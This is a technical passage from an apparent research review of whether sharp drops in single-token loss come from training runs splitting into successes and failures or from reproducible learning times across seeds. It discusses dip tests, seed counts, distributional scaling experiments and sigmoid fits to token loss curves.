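Suppose one seed gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02. Their losses are 0.03 and 5.64 bits, with a mean of 2.84. Their mean probability is 0.5, which corresponds to a loss of 1 bit. The mean loss is the expected loss of one of the two models picked at random. The loss of the mean probability is the loss of a pooled model that averages the two predictions. It can never be higher than the mean loss, because the negative logarithm is convex.

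The mean loss depends heavily on how low a probability the failed runs assign to the correct token. If the second seed's probability were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the mean loss would rise by 3.3 bits, to about 6.2, while the pooled loss would rise by only 0.03 bits. This sensitivity can also produce a misleading drop. If the second seed's probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.02 between one model size and the next, the mean loss would fall by 3.3 bits, even though no more runs had learned the token.

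When each run either learns a token or doesn't, the mean probability assigned to the token stays close to the chance that a run learns it. In the example with four model sizes, the mean probability is 0.12, 0.28, 0.53 and 0.79. It is better than the mean loss for estimating how many runs succeed, but it barely changes when runs that still fail improve. Neither average is enough to tell whether the runs fall into two groups.

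Averaging over tokens instead of seeds can cause similar problems, because two models can have the same average loss but quite different distributions of token losses. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a language model's future accuracy on 66 tasks from its record so far. The network did better when given the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens than when given only the average. They converted losses to probabilities because losses have no upper limit, and found that this generally gave better predictors.

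### A test with ten seeds at five sizes

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with 12,000 parameters, recommends reporting success rates over many seeds and treating a dramatic transition in one run as "a hypothesis to be refuted rather than a result". PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of its five model sizes, which is enough for a fairly thorough attempt to refute an apparent transition in a single token's loss.

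1. **Record the losses.** Take the final checkpoint of all fifty runs and record the loss on several million tokens of text that none of them trained on, so that memorised passages don't count. Decide beforehand whether to include seeds 3 and 4 at 410M.
2. **Select tokens on half the seeds.** At each size, set five seeds aside. Use the other five to list tokens whose mean loss has a plateau and a drop. Make a second list of tokens on which the five seeds disagree strongly, since the first list will miss those whose success probability rises gradually.
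3. **Examine the other half.** For each listed token and each size, plot the five fresh losses, compute their mean and spread, and test for two groups. Then swap the halves and repeat.
4. **Simulate smooth learning.** Give every token an expected loss that falls smoothly with size, and scatter the simulated runs around it in a single group, with the same standard deviation as the real ones and no losses below zero. Put these artificial data through the same selection and the same tests.
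5. **Correct for the number of tokens.** Compare how many real tokens and how many simulated ones pass. The simulated count is an estimate of how many of the real passes are false.

The simulation serves the same purpose for tokens as Harris's imaginary rats did for conditioning. Its weakness is that it assumes a shape for the noise. If real seed noise has a longer tail than the simulated noise, some tokens will seem to have two groups of seeds when they have one group and a few outliers. The noise on unselected tokens with similar average losses would be a better guide than a bell curve.

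Hartigan's dip test is a common way to check whether losses fall into two groups. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues got a clear result with it on the losses of 80 partly retrained models. With ten seeds, it can work only if the split is fairly even. If nine losses lie close together and one is far away, no test of shape alone can distinguish a small second group from a long tail.

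Testing many tokens also requires a strict correction. A token passes one simple test if all five fresh seeds at the larger size have lower losses on it than all five at the smaller size. If size made no difference, 1 token in 252 would pass by luck, or about ten of the 2,400 selected tokens, so a single pass would not prove that size matters for that token. If 200 passed, only about 5% of those passes should be due to luck. That result would establish that size matters for those tokens, but showing that the change is sharp would still require a comparison with simulated smooth learning.

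Testing more tokens can't remove all the uncertainty, because the losses still come from the same fifty networks, and tokens that need the same piece of knowledge may succeed or fail together. An accurate margin of error for the count therefore requires resampling the seeds.

The same data allow a similar analysis over the course of training. One can measure the width of the drop directly in each run and compare it with the spread of learning times across seeds. Ten seeds are more useful for this than for estimating a success probability, because every run that learns the token contributes a full curve.

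### How much ten seeds can detect

If one run in ten learns a token at some size, there is a 35% chance that none of ten seeds learns it, and a 59% chance that none of the five seeds left after selection does. It takes 29 seeds to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends using many seeds for this reason, after a small number of runs in its grokking experiments converged faster than the rest.

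The means are also imprecise. If half the runs end 5 bits below the other half, the standard deviation is 2.5 bits, so the mean of ten seeds has a standard error of about 0.8 bits, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 1.1 bits. In the example with four sizes, the mean falls by only 1.0 to 1.4 bits at each step, so ten seeds per size are too few to reliably detect even that the mean loss on a single token falls from one size to the next.

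The success probability is hardly easier to estimate. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true probability from 19% to 81%. The clearest possible result would be ten failures at 160M and ten successes at 410M. At the 95% confidence level for each size, even that allows a success probability as high as 26% at 160M and as low as 74% at 410M. A token with this result has a steep rise in success probability, but not necessarily a threshold.

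Ten seeds are better at showing whether the losses form two groups with an empty middle. If the losses at some size were spread evenly between 0 and 5 bits, the chance that none of the ten would fall in the middle third is about 1.7%. An empty middle third is therefore decent evidence of two groups for a token chosen in advance, but among 10,000 tokens with evenly spread losses, about 170 would show one by chance. This makes the test much better for estimating how common two groups are among sharp-looking tokens than for proving that any particular token has them.

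Apparently no one has published a run of this whole test on ordinary text, though a little-known one may exist. Michaud's extra seeds at 160M cover one part of it. Since all the checkpoints are public, the full test would mainly require running fifty fairly small models over the text.

Above 410M parameters, there are too few repeated runs. The DataDecide models that Hu and colleagues used go up to 1 billion parameters but have only three seeds. If each run has a 0.1 probability of success, all three will fail about 73% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 and saved at 21 points during training. These checkpoints would be ideal for testing whether tokens whose loss drops at 410M still have low loss in much larger models, but they were not public as of 2025.

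## Tasks on which training runs split into success and failure

Ten seeds per size are rarely enough to tell whether the losses on one token form two groups. On small artificial tasks, a run takes only a few hours, so researchers can do hundreds. Zhao and colleagues used such tasks and also partly retrained a larger language model many times. On every task, they found settings where some copies of a model learned a skill and others, differing only in their seed, did not.

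One view is that scale gradually changes the odds that a training run learns a skill. Other views are that a skill becomes available at a particular scale, or that jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

| Task | Models | What varied | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Small transformers, trained from scratch | Width 64 to 1,024 with 4 layers; 1 to 8 layers at width 512 | 250 |
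| Reversed addition | Small transformers, trained from scratch | Width 64 to 768 with 6 layers; 1 to 12 layers at width 512 | 200 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, partly retrained | Share of MMLU in the training data; model size | 80, but 20 for the 1.5B data mixes |
| Question formation | Small transformers, trained from scratch | Share of sentences that favour the correct rule; 3 to 6 layers | 80 |

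Each counting run took up to two hours on one GPU, and each addition run took up to six. All the runs together would take at most about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than one training run of the 6.9B Pythia model.

### Counting and adding beyond the training length

In the counting task, the model gets two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from the first to the second. The test uses sequences of 60 numbers, twice as long as those the models learned to handle in training. In the addition task, the test length is 40 digits, again longer than in training. The digits run from the units upwards, so each carry is known before the model needs it, and labels mark which digits belong together. An answer is correct only if every token is right.

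*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) had already found that success on such sums depends on the seed. Some runs added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while others did much worse. The runs covered every combination of three seeds for the initial weights and five for the data order, and the paper describes both as likely sources of the differences.

Zhao and colleagues joined up runs with the same seed number at different sizes and scored each curve on two measures borrowed from BIG-Bench. If $d_i$ is the change in accuracy from one size to the next, and $I$ is the difference between the best and worst accuracy (negative if the worst comes later), then

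$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(d_i^2)}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}(d_i^2)}}$$

A curve that rises from 0 to 1 in six equal steps scores 6 on both linearity and breakthroughness. If one step is 0.9 and the other five are 0.02 each, linearity falls to about 2.7 and breakthroughness rises to 50. The five curves with the highest breakthroughness jump from failure to success, while the five with the highest linearity rise fairly steadily.

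Sharing a seed number doesn't make runs of different sizes related, so each curve is effectively a random draw of one run per size. The examples are extremes from 200 or more curves, so they can't show how common either shape is, but they do show that the same experiment, repeated with new seeds, can look emergent or smooth. A smooth curve requires several runs with intermediate accuracy, so at some sizes there must be runs between the failure and success groups.

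The most common outcome switches abruptly, while the mean tends to change more slowly. Zhao and colleagues compared whole distributions by measuring their Wasserstein distance from the largest model's results. With equal numbers of runs, this distance can be computed by sorting both sets of accuracies, pairing them in order and taking the root-mean-square difference. If every run scored either 0 or 1, the distance between results with success probabilities $q$ and $q^*$ would be $\sqrt{|q^*-q|}$, so it does not change linearly with the probability of success.

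The first version of the study, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found that depth mainly affected the chance of success, while width improved the average performance of successful runs. Later results on the counting task complicated this. In four-layer networks, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased. Runs that scored at least 50% kept improving with width, so the fall came from a lower chance of success. The distribution across runs also changed suddenly near the width where mean accuracy was lowest, which doesn't fit a steady improvement in the chance of success.

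If predicting some token depends on depth as these tasks do, the success probability could be lower for the 1.0B Pythia model than for the 410M one, because the larger model has fewer layers.

### The smallest model that can succeed

Below some model size, every run fails. Zhao and colleagues propose that successful runs appear once a model reaches the minimum capacity the task requires. They acknowledge that these runs can appear abruptly, but argue that this happens well before most runs succeed. The jump in the typical run would then come later, from a gradual rise in the odds of success.

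Addition fits this better than counting does. The split in addition is strongest at two and four layers and at widths of 256 and 512, and some runs still fail at the largest sizes. In counting, no one-layer model of any width succeeded at 60 numbers, although all of them were nearly perfect at 30. With two layers and a width of 512, about a quarter of runs failed. Adding one layer therefore took the success probability from about zero to about 75%, so the first successes appeared at the same depth as a majority of successes.

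This is close to a common jump, in which nearly every seed changes at the same size. The experiment can't resolve the change more finely because the number of layers must be a whole number. The 250 failures are also compatible with a success probability of up to about 1.2%, so an apparent threshold may partly reflect successes becoming common enough to observe.

A hard limit is still plausible, because some computations need two layers in succession. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) relied on such a limit for control runs in another task, continuing repeated sequences. None of five one-layer networks learned the task, while all 30 two-layer networks trained with different seeds did.

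### Relearning how to answer exam questions

For a test closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They gave new random weights to the last attention layer and to the output head, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Then they continued training on a mix of text that included MMLU questions.

With 10% MMLU in the training data, the 80 copies of the 0.5B model split into two groups. One stayed near 0% accuracy, and the other reached 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, or more. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. All copies of the 1.5B model did so with 10% MMLU, and they split into two groups at lower shares. More MMLU data and a larger model both made success more likely.

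But much of what the successful runs had learned was the answer format. A model with accuracy near zero is not giving valid answer letters, and some of the successful runs were only guessing among valid letters. A model that divides its probability evenly among the four letters has a loss of 2 bits on the answer. If the four letters equally share only 1% of the probability, the loss is about 8.6 bits. Learning the format can therefore reduce the loss by about 6.6 bits without any gain in knowledge of the subject. A sharp drop on a token that names a fact could have a similar cause, for instance if the larger model has learned the layout of the page rather than the fact.

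Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found the same gap between knowledge and format in ordinary pretraining. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU when choosing the letter of an answer, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Accuracy was 37.5% when the models instead scored the text of each answer, so they had learned some answers for which they could not choose the right letter.

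None of the ten runs had improved sharply by then, though a rare success could easily fail to appear in only ten runs. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its accuracy and the probability it assigned to the correct answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. This is consistent with the model suddenly acquiring a skill, but the evidence comes from a single run.

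The 80 copies of Qwen share all the layers that Zhao and colleagues left in place, and thus most of what the original model had learned, so they are not independent pretraining runs either. The experiment measures how reliably a new top layer learns to use that knowledge. The odds of success could be quite different for a model trained from scratch.

### Two rules for forming a question

The fourth task is to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "The girl who can sing will dance", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary and gives "Will the girl who can sing dance?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the girl who sing will dance?" Linguists call the correct rule hierarchical because it follows the structure of the sentence, and they call the simpler rule linear.

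All the questions in the training data fit both rules. The models also learn to copy statements, and the ones with a clause in the middle favour the hierarchical rule. The test uses only sentences for which the rules give different answers, so a model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one.

When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%, so a larger model could do far worse than a typical small one. The three-layer models seem to apply both rules inconsistently, so they don't fit a simple division into success and failure. The six-layer models that fail have learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

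Changing the data mix made the probability of success jump, which the theory of gradually changing odds does not predict. Once the share of sentences favouring the hierarchical rule reached 10%, mean accuracy rose sharply from near 0% to 80%. The runs at that point were split between 0% and 80–100%, so at least four fifths of them must have been in the upper group.

The spacing of the data mixes may explain some of this. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), an earlier study of the same task with 50 seeds, found that 1% of such sentences reliably led to the linear rule, provided the sentences were varied enough. The change seems to lie between 1% and 10%, a tenfold range that leaves room for a gradual rise. But the two studies trained their models for different lengths of time, so their results may not be directly comparable.

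Qin and colleagues also found runs that never settled. They measured instability as the average absolute change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Stable runs always ended at 0% or 100% accuracy. Unstable runs swung between the rules, so their final accuracy depends on when training stops. The split into two groups was clear only after excluding these runs. Zhao and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps instead of 300,000, which may have given more runs time to settle.

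If a token's loss also swings like this late in training, an unstable run might look like either a success or a failure at the final checkpoint. Measuring the loss at several late checkpoints would distinguish such a run from one that has learned the token.

### Hartigan's dip test

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that pass/fail scoring can create jumps. If scoring alone had created the two groups of runs, they should merge under a continuous measure. For counting and addition, Zhao and colleagues took the lowest probability that a model gives to any token of the correct sequence and averaged it over test sequences. They also used a version based on the highest loss. An average over all tokens would have hidden the failures, because most tokens are correct even in a failed answer.

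Two groups remained on both tasks, though the failed runs varied more on counting. The groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on MMLU and question formation. In the MMLU runs with only 5% MMLU data, models with uniformly low accuracy still formed separate groups by loss, so using a pass mark can hide a split as well as create one.

They checked the splits in loss with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined using the share of observations at or below each value. For seeds, let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ runs with a loss of at most $x$. If the losses have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two groups it is steep, then flat, then steep again. The dip is

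$$D = \min_G \max_x |F_n(x)-G(x)|$$

where $G$ can be any cumulative curve with a single peak. In other words, the test finds the single-peaked curve that fits best and measures its largest error.

Suppose the runs form two groups so tight that each has practically one loss, and the smaller group contains a share $s$ of the runs. $G$ can jump only at its peak, so the best-fitting $G$ jumps at the larger group and is continuous at the smaller one. There it must miss by at least half the height of the jump, so the dip is about $s/2$. The dip is 0.25 for an even split, but only 0.05 if the smaller group contains one run in ten.

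To get a p-value, one draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and finds the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. In large samples, the uniform distribution is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to distinguish from two groups, so the test is conservative. Maechler's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* gives an example in which the test usually finds no significant split between two sets of 50 points drawn from bell curves three standard deviations apart. A significant result is therefore fairly strong evidence of more than one peak, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of a single peak.

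For the 0.5B Qwen model at 10% MMLU, the p-value was below 0.001. The result for question formation was also significant. These results are hard to attribute to a pass mark or to chance, but they depend on the scale of measurement. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct token, and suppose that the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, form one bell curve centred on zero across seeds. The probabilities then have two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the log-odds exceeds $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). The loss also has two peaks for some broad bell curves of log-odds.

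Changing the scale cannot create a truly empty gap, because it only moves the existing runs. A dip test on the log-odds and a count of the runs in the middle would therefore strengthen the evidence. Both are easy to do for a token in Pythia.

### What a split in an average implies

The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 Qwen copies had a single, nearly symmetric peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that splits are specific to emergent tasks and not just caused by training noise. The contrast is real, but it is weak evidence about single tokens, because independent splits on many tokens would cancel out in the average.

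The split on MMLU is more surprising because the test has about 14,000 questions, and the average loss would not split if each run learned each answer independently. Most of the questions must improve together, as one would expect if the runs differ in whether they have learned the answer format. A token whose loss drops because of one obscure fact does not improve together with a large set of other tokens, so a benchmark score would not show whether runs split on it.

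Overall loss can split too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight seeds of a model trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Five runs had a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three had 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The loss of these three failed runs was 0.13 to 1.0 bits higher than that of the worst successful run. Failures like these would raise the loss on many tokens at once, so when runs split into two groups on one token, it helps to check first whether the runs with the higher loss also do badly overall.

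### Chosen tasks and ordinary text

Three of the four tasks test models on inputs unlike their training data. The counting runs split on long sequences, and the question-formation runs split on sentences where the two rules give different results. Qin and colleagues found that all their runs had similar training loss and scored perfectly on the ambiguous questions. The training questions didn't penalise the wrong rule, so small differences in the initial weights could determine which rule a run learned.

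On ordinary text, training does penalise a wrong prediction if similar text appears often enough. Splits are therefore probably less common there than on these tasks. Within ordinary text, they are probably more likely on rare names and facts, because a run sees few examples of them. The experiments don't test this conjecture. The tasks were also good candidates for a split from the outset, so we can't use them to estimate what share of sharp drops in Pythia come from runs splitting into two groups.

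Across the ten models of Madaan and colleagues, no benchmark accuracy in the main comparison had a standard deviation much above two percentage points at the end of training. If one run had scored ten points above the rest, the standard deviation would have been at least about three. So the runs don't seem to have split on any skill that strongly affects a whole ordinary benchmark, although they could have split on individual questions without it showing in the average.

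*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reproduces the random scaling result in complete pretraining runs, using ten Pythia seeds at several sizes, on natural-language tasks and simple exercises such as copying a string of numbers. The effect therefore does not require partial retraining. But researchers chose these tasks and scored them over many examples; they did not survey positions in ordinary text.

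### Forecasting the odds

If training runs split into successes and failures, a forecast needs both the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of successful runs. Extrapolating the mean across runs can mislead about both, as it would have on the counting task.

One could fit the success probability $q$ with a logistic curve in model size $N$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a+b\ln N$$

and fit the performance of successful runs separately. Suppose that 200 runs at each of three successive sizes, each twice as large as the last, give 4, 12 and 32 successes. The odds roughly triple at each doubling. If that continues, the success probability will be about 36% at the next size and 63% at the one after.

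Someone who trained just one run at each of the first three sizes would have a 77% chance of seeing only failures. The typical run would then seem to start succeeding suddenly two sizes later. Rare successes at small sizes are an early sign of this change, but finding them takes many seeds. If the success probability is 2%, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

This approach can fail in at least two ways. Models below the minimum capacity provide no successes to extrapolate from, and on the counting task, adding a single layer raised the success probability from about zero to 75%. The success probability may also fall before it rises, as it did when width increased, and a logistic curve can't fit a fall followed by a rise.

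*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) gives one average over all runs and another over the successful ones, because the runs split so clearly into successes and failures. With one method, six of eight runs succeeded, and those six had a mean score of 0.83. The 95% interval for the success probability is wide, from about 35% to 97%. The failed runs had still learned the easiest class of equations.

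Measurements of the network's internals during training may improve the forecast. Howe trained 30 small transformers, and all of them learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An attention head that attends to the previous token formed first, typically 975 steps before the skill appeared. Howe set the forecast rule using 15 of the seeds, and its 300-step intervals contained the step at which the skill appeared for all of the other 15.

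The rule predicts when a run will succeed, not whether it will. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, the same attention head also formed in ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning the skill, so the rule gave a false alarm on all ten. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well as the head removed the false alarms.

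## The same tokens followed through repeated training runs

All 30 of Howe's small transformers learned to continue repeated sequences within about 1,750 steps of each other. If the loss on a token in ordinary text also drops at about the same step in every run, noise between random seeds is a poor explanation for the drop.

### A million tokens in five runs

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with different initial weights and a different data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, spaced 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 steps apart by the end. At every checkpoint, they recorded the loss on each of a million tokens, taken from ten positions in each of 100,000 sequences that the models had not trained on.

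Single-token curves are noisy, so they fitted each with a smoothed curve of 25 straight pieces, with the logarithm of the training step on the horizontal axis. They then computed five measures for every token.

| Measure | Definition | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Mean loss over the last quarter of training | 0.98 |
| Variability within a run | Standard deviation of the loss over the last quarter | 0.65 |
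| Age of acquisition | Logarithm of the first step at which the fitted curve is halfway from the loss of a random guess to its own minimum | 0.84 |
| Forgetting | Sum of all the rises along the fitted curve | 0.79 |
| Variability between runs | Mean squared distance between the fitted curves of different runs | 0.80 (between different sets of three runs) |

The loss on many tokens rose or fell suddenly, and the same peaks and dips often appeared in all five runs. The median token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Chang and colleagues argue that such changes can't come from the particular text used at that step, because each run used the text in a different order. They infer that a network can learn some things only after it has learned others, so a drop can't happen until the network reaches the right state.

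The age of acquisition can miss a sharp drop in loss. A random guess among the 50,004 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of about 15.6 bits, so for a token that ends at 0.5 bits, the halfway point is about 8 bits. If the loss falls to a plateau at 5.6 bits early in training and drops to 0.5 bits much later, it passes the halfway point during the first fall, and the age of acquisition marks that fall instead of the later drop.

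That early fall depends heavily on how common the token is. Frequency alone explains 76% of the variation in tokens' average age of acquisition across the five runs. Given the correlation of 0.84 between runs, frequency explains about 67% of the variation in a single run. Only about half of the remaining 33% is shared by two runs, so the correlation between runs would be roughly 0.5 among equally frequent tokens.

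How closely whole curves match is better evidence, since it includes late drops, but it also reflects the level of the loss, which is much more repeatable than the timing of drops. The runs also had more in common than most, because they went through the same 5.1 billion tokens about six times. After the first pass, every network had seen the same text equally often.

Overall, the losses in any two runs had a correlation above 0.95 after step 1,000. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that such correlations can hide differences. For example, two models that predict only from how common each word is would have a correlation near one even if one were far more confident than the other. Losses on single tokens can also differ by chance despite a high correlation. If losses have a standard deviation of 3.5 bits across tokens, a correlation of 0.95 still allows two runs to differ by about 1.1 bits on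 a typical token, which is also the rough estimate for Pythia seeds at 410M.

Variation between runs seems to be concentrated on certain tokens. Chang and colleagues computed tokens' variability scores from different sets of three runs, and the scores from different sets had a correlation of 0.80. Any two sets share at least one run, which inflates this figure. Frequent tokens varied less. When the tokenizer had split a word, the pieces after the first usually reached a low final loss but varied a lot between runs. Rare names often consist of several pieces, so a search for drops that end at a low loss may find many of these variable tokens.

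### A drop as a sigmoid

In June 2026, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, by Wang, Yang, Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and two universities, took the idea to much larger models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and recorded the loss on a fixed set of tokens at successive checkpoints. To each token's curve they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs downhill:

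$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the position on the horizontal axis, in this case the training step. The term in square brackets goes from close to 1 long before the drop to close to 0 long after it, so the loss falls from an upper plateau of $\ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i$ to a lower plateau of $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The size of the drop is $\Delta_i$, and the learning time $\tau_i$ is the point where the loss is halfway down. The sharpness $\lambda_i$ determines the width of the drop, with the loss going from 10% to 90% of the way down over a distance of about $4.4/\lambda_i$.

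Wang and colleagues compared the same tokens in the main training run and two extra runs with different seeds. In the examples they print, the loss falls at similar steps and with a similar shape in all three. They conclude that the timing of the drop depends mainly on the token rather than on chance in training.

This is direct evidence of reproducible drops in ordinary text, but the comparison relies on a few plotted examples. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the three sets of learning times or the share of tokens whose drops coincide. A larger set of 50 curves, five from each tenth of the training range, shows localised drops at many different times. Those curves are "high-signal" examples, so they show what clear drops look like but not how common such drops are.

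An appendix measures how stable the learning order is on an artificial task. Wang and colleagues trained two models to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, one on equal shares of each length and the other mostly on short expressions. Both models learned 5,955 of the 10,000 test examples within the recorded period. The researchers ranked these examples by when each model learned them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, with more scatter among examples learned late.

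Most of this agreement could come from the lengths alone, because both models learned short expressions first. If two models learn the same $k$ equally large groups in the same order, but learn the examples within each group in random order, the correlation between the two runs is $1-1/k^2$, which is 0.89 for three groups. The agreement shows that difficulty predicts learning order well under different data mixes, but it doesn't show that any particular example keeps its place among others of the same length. It also doesn't directly measure how learning times vary between seeds on ordinary text.

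### From learning times to the average loss

Wang and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the average loss from the single-token drops. They worked with the rate at which the loss falls, $-d\ell_i/da$, which turns a sigmoid into a single hump centred on $\tau_i$. The area under the hump is $\Delta_i$. If all tokens have humps of about the same shape, the rate at which the average loss $L$ falls is a convolution:

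$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The function $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times, and $g$ is the average of the tokens' humps after centring each one on zero. The integral adds up copies of $g$, one centred at each learning time and scaled by how many tokens have that learning time. The average loss therefore falls quickly at steps where many tokens are in the middle of their drops.

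When $g$ is narrow compared with the range over which $p$ changes, the rate of fall has nearly the same shape as $p$. So if the average loss falls towards its limit as $a^{-\alpha}$, the learning times must be distributed roughly as $\tau^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Wang and colleagues found a distribution close to a power law, and their reconstruction closely matched the measured rate of fall. They repeated the test on a 19-million-parameter model with four combinations of training text and tokenizer, and the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the measured rate.

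The good match is weaker evidence of discrete learning than it appears. If a flexible curve fits each token's loss well, the average of the fits will match the average loss whether the individual losses drop suddenly or slowly. The convolution doesn't require narrow humps either. Its success depends largely on the spread of learning times, which Wang and colleagues measured from the same curves they then averaged.

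The humps may look alike partly because they were computed from fitted sigmoids, which always give a symmetrical hump with one peak, even if the actual loss fell in several stages. Lining up curves on their fitted centres also resembles what Harris did with simulated rats, where gradual learning with random variation produced a sudden jump.

If late drops take as few training steps as early ones, that would count against the simplest account of quanta. In the model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to start rising, and the rise itself lasts ten times as long. The shared hump that Wang and colleagues found has roughly the same width at every learning time.

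The average loss could also follow a power law without a spread of learning times. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives one from the softmax function, which turns a network's output scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss. When the correct distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, the loss falls as training time to the power of −1/3, so doubling the training time cuts the reducible loss by about 21%. The paper reports that the Pythia models' predictions are concentrated enough for this to apply, and that their loss follows the same law.

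### What a good sigmoid fit does not show

A sigmoid can fit a gradual fall very well. Far to the right of its centre, it is practically an exponential decay, so it closely fits a loss that decays exponentially from the first step, but places the learning time before training began. Near its centre, a wide sigmoid is almost a straight line, so if its two plateaus can take any value, it can fit a steady decline over the whole run as closely as one likes.

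The fitted width is therefore more informative than the quality of the fit. The median sharpness in the 1.5B experiment was 0.313, so the middle 80% of a typical drop spans about 14 units. Wang and colleagues don't state the unit. If it is a billion training tokens, a typical drop takes up about 5% of the run, which would count as localised, but if it is 10 billion, the drop takes up almost half of the run.

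The median drop among the sigmoids fitted in this study was 0.815, or about 1.2 bits if the loss is in nats. A drop of that size roughly doubles the probability of the correct token. The typical drop here is much smaller than the ones that started the debate, in which the loss fell from several bits to almost none.

Wang and colleagues published the loss curves of a million tokens, which would allow at least three further checks:

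- **Widths.** Plot the distribution of $4.4/\lambda$ as a share of the training run, separately for large and small drops.
- **Rival curves.** Fit a sigmoid and a gradual curve to half of the checkpoints and compare their errors on the other half, so that a more flexible curve gains no advantage by following the noise.
- **Rises.** The fits allow $\Delta$ to be negative, for tokens whose loss goes up. If random fluctuations produce many of the fitted learning times, rises should be almost as common as drops of the same size. Real learning would produce many more drops.

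These checks would show whether drops in the main run are sharp. Testing whether the drops recur would also require the fitted learning times of the same tokens in the other two runs.

### Noisy curves and power laws in OLMo-2

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reached a different conclusion about the shape of the curves. It used OLMo-2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on several different amounts of text. The loss curves of single tokens were often noisy and had no obvious common shape, though a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss followed a clean power law only when it covered enough tokens.

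The two studies agree that the smooth average hides single-token curves that vary widely. They disagree about the shape of those curves, which Wang and colleagues argue from their examples do not follow power laws. The studies used different models, text and ways of choosing examples, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Fits of this kind also can't easily distinguish an abrupt drop from a power law when the drop is small. A straight line explains 75% of the variance of a perfectly abrupt drop in the middle of the axis, and its typical error is a quarter of the size of the drop. For a 1.2-bit drop, that error is 0.3 bits, which is easy to miss if the loss fluctuates by half a bit between checkpoints. For a 5-bit drop, the error is about 1.25 bits, so a good power-law fit would be real evidence against an abrupt drop.

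Both studies could therefore be right, with a minority of tokens showing large, narrow drops and the majority improving a little at a time, as the weak quanta hypothesis proposes. Wang and colleagues themselves use power laws to predict the loss on whole training samples when choosing what to train on next. That is consistent with the OLMo-2 result, because the loss on each sample averages over many tokens.

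### Sixty models without repeated seeds

Wang and colleagues extended the analysis from training steps to the amount of data and model size. To study size, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens. They measured size by computation per token because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. Learning times from the token curves again had a long-tailed distribution, and the convolution again matched the average.

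They mention no repeated seeds among the 60 models. They tuned the architecture and training settings to get close to the best possible loss at each size, so models of neighbouring sizes may also differ in architecture, training settings and seed. Choosing the best runs also favours lucky ones, although luck changes the average loss only slightly.

A sigmoid fitted to such a curve can't separate the effect of size from luck, because each point is a different network. If the smallest few models happen to do badly on a token, the fit may show a sharp drop and a precise learning time that wouldn't recur with new seeds. A fine grid of sizes makes this less likely, because a long plateau would require many models in a row to have similar luck.

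Chang et al. and Wang et al. provide evidence of reproducible drops over training steps at a fixed model size. This evidence does not directly resolve the objection about Pythia's scaling curves.

### Why learning times might recur

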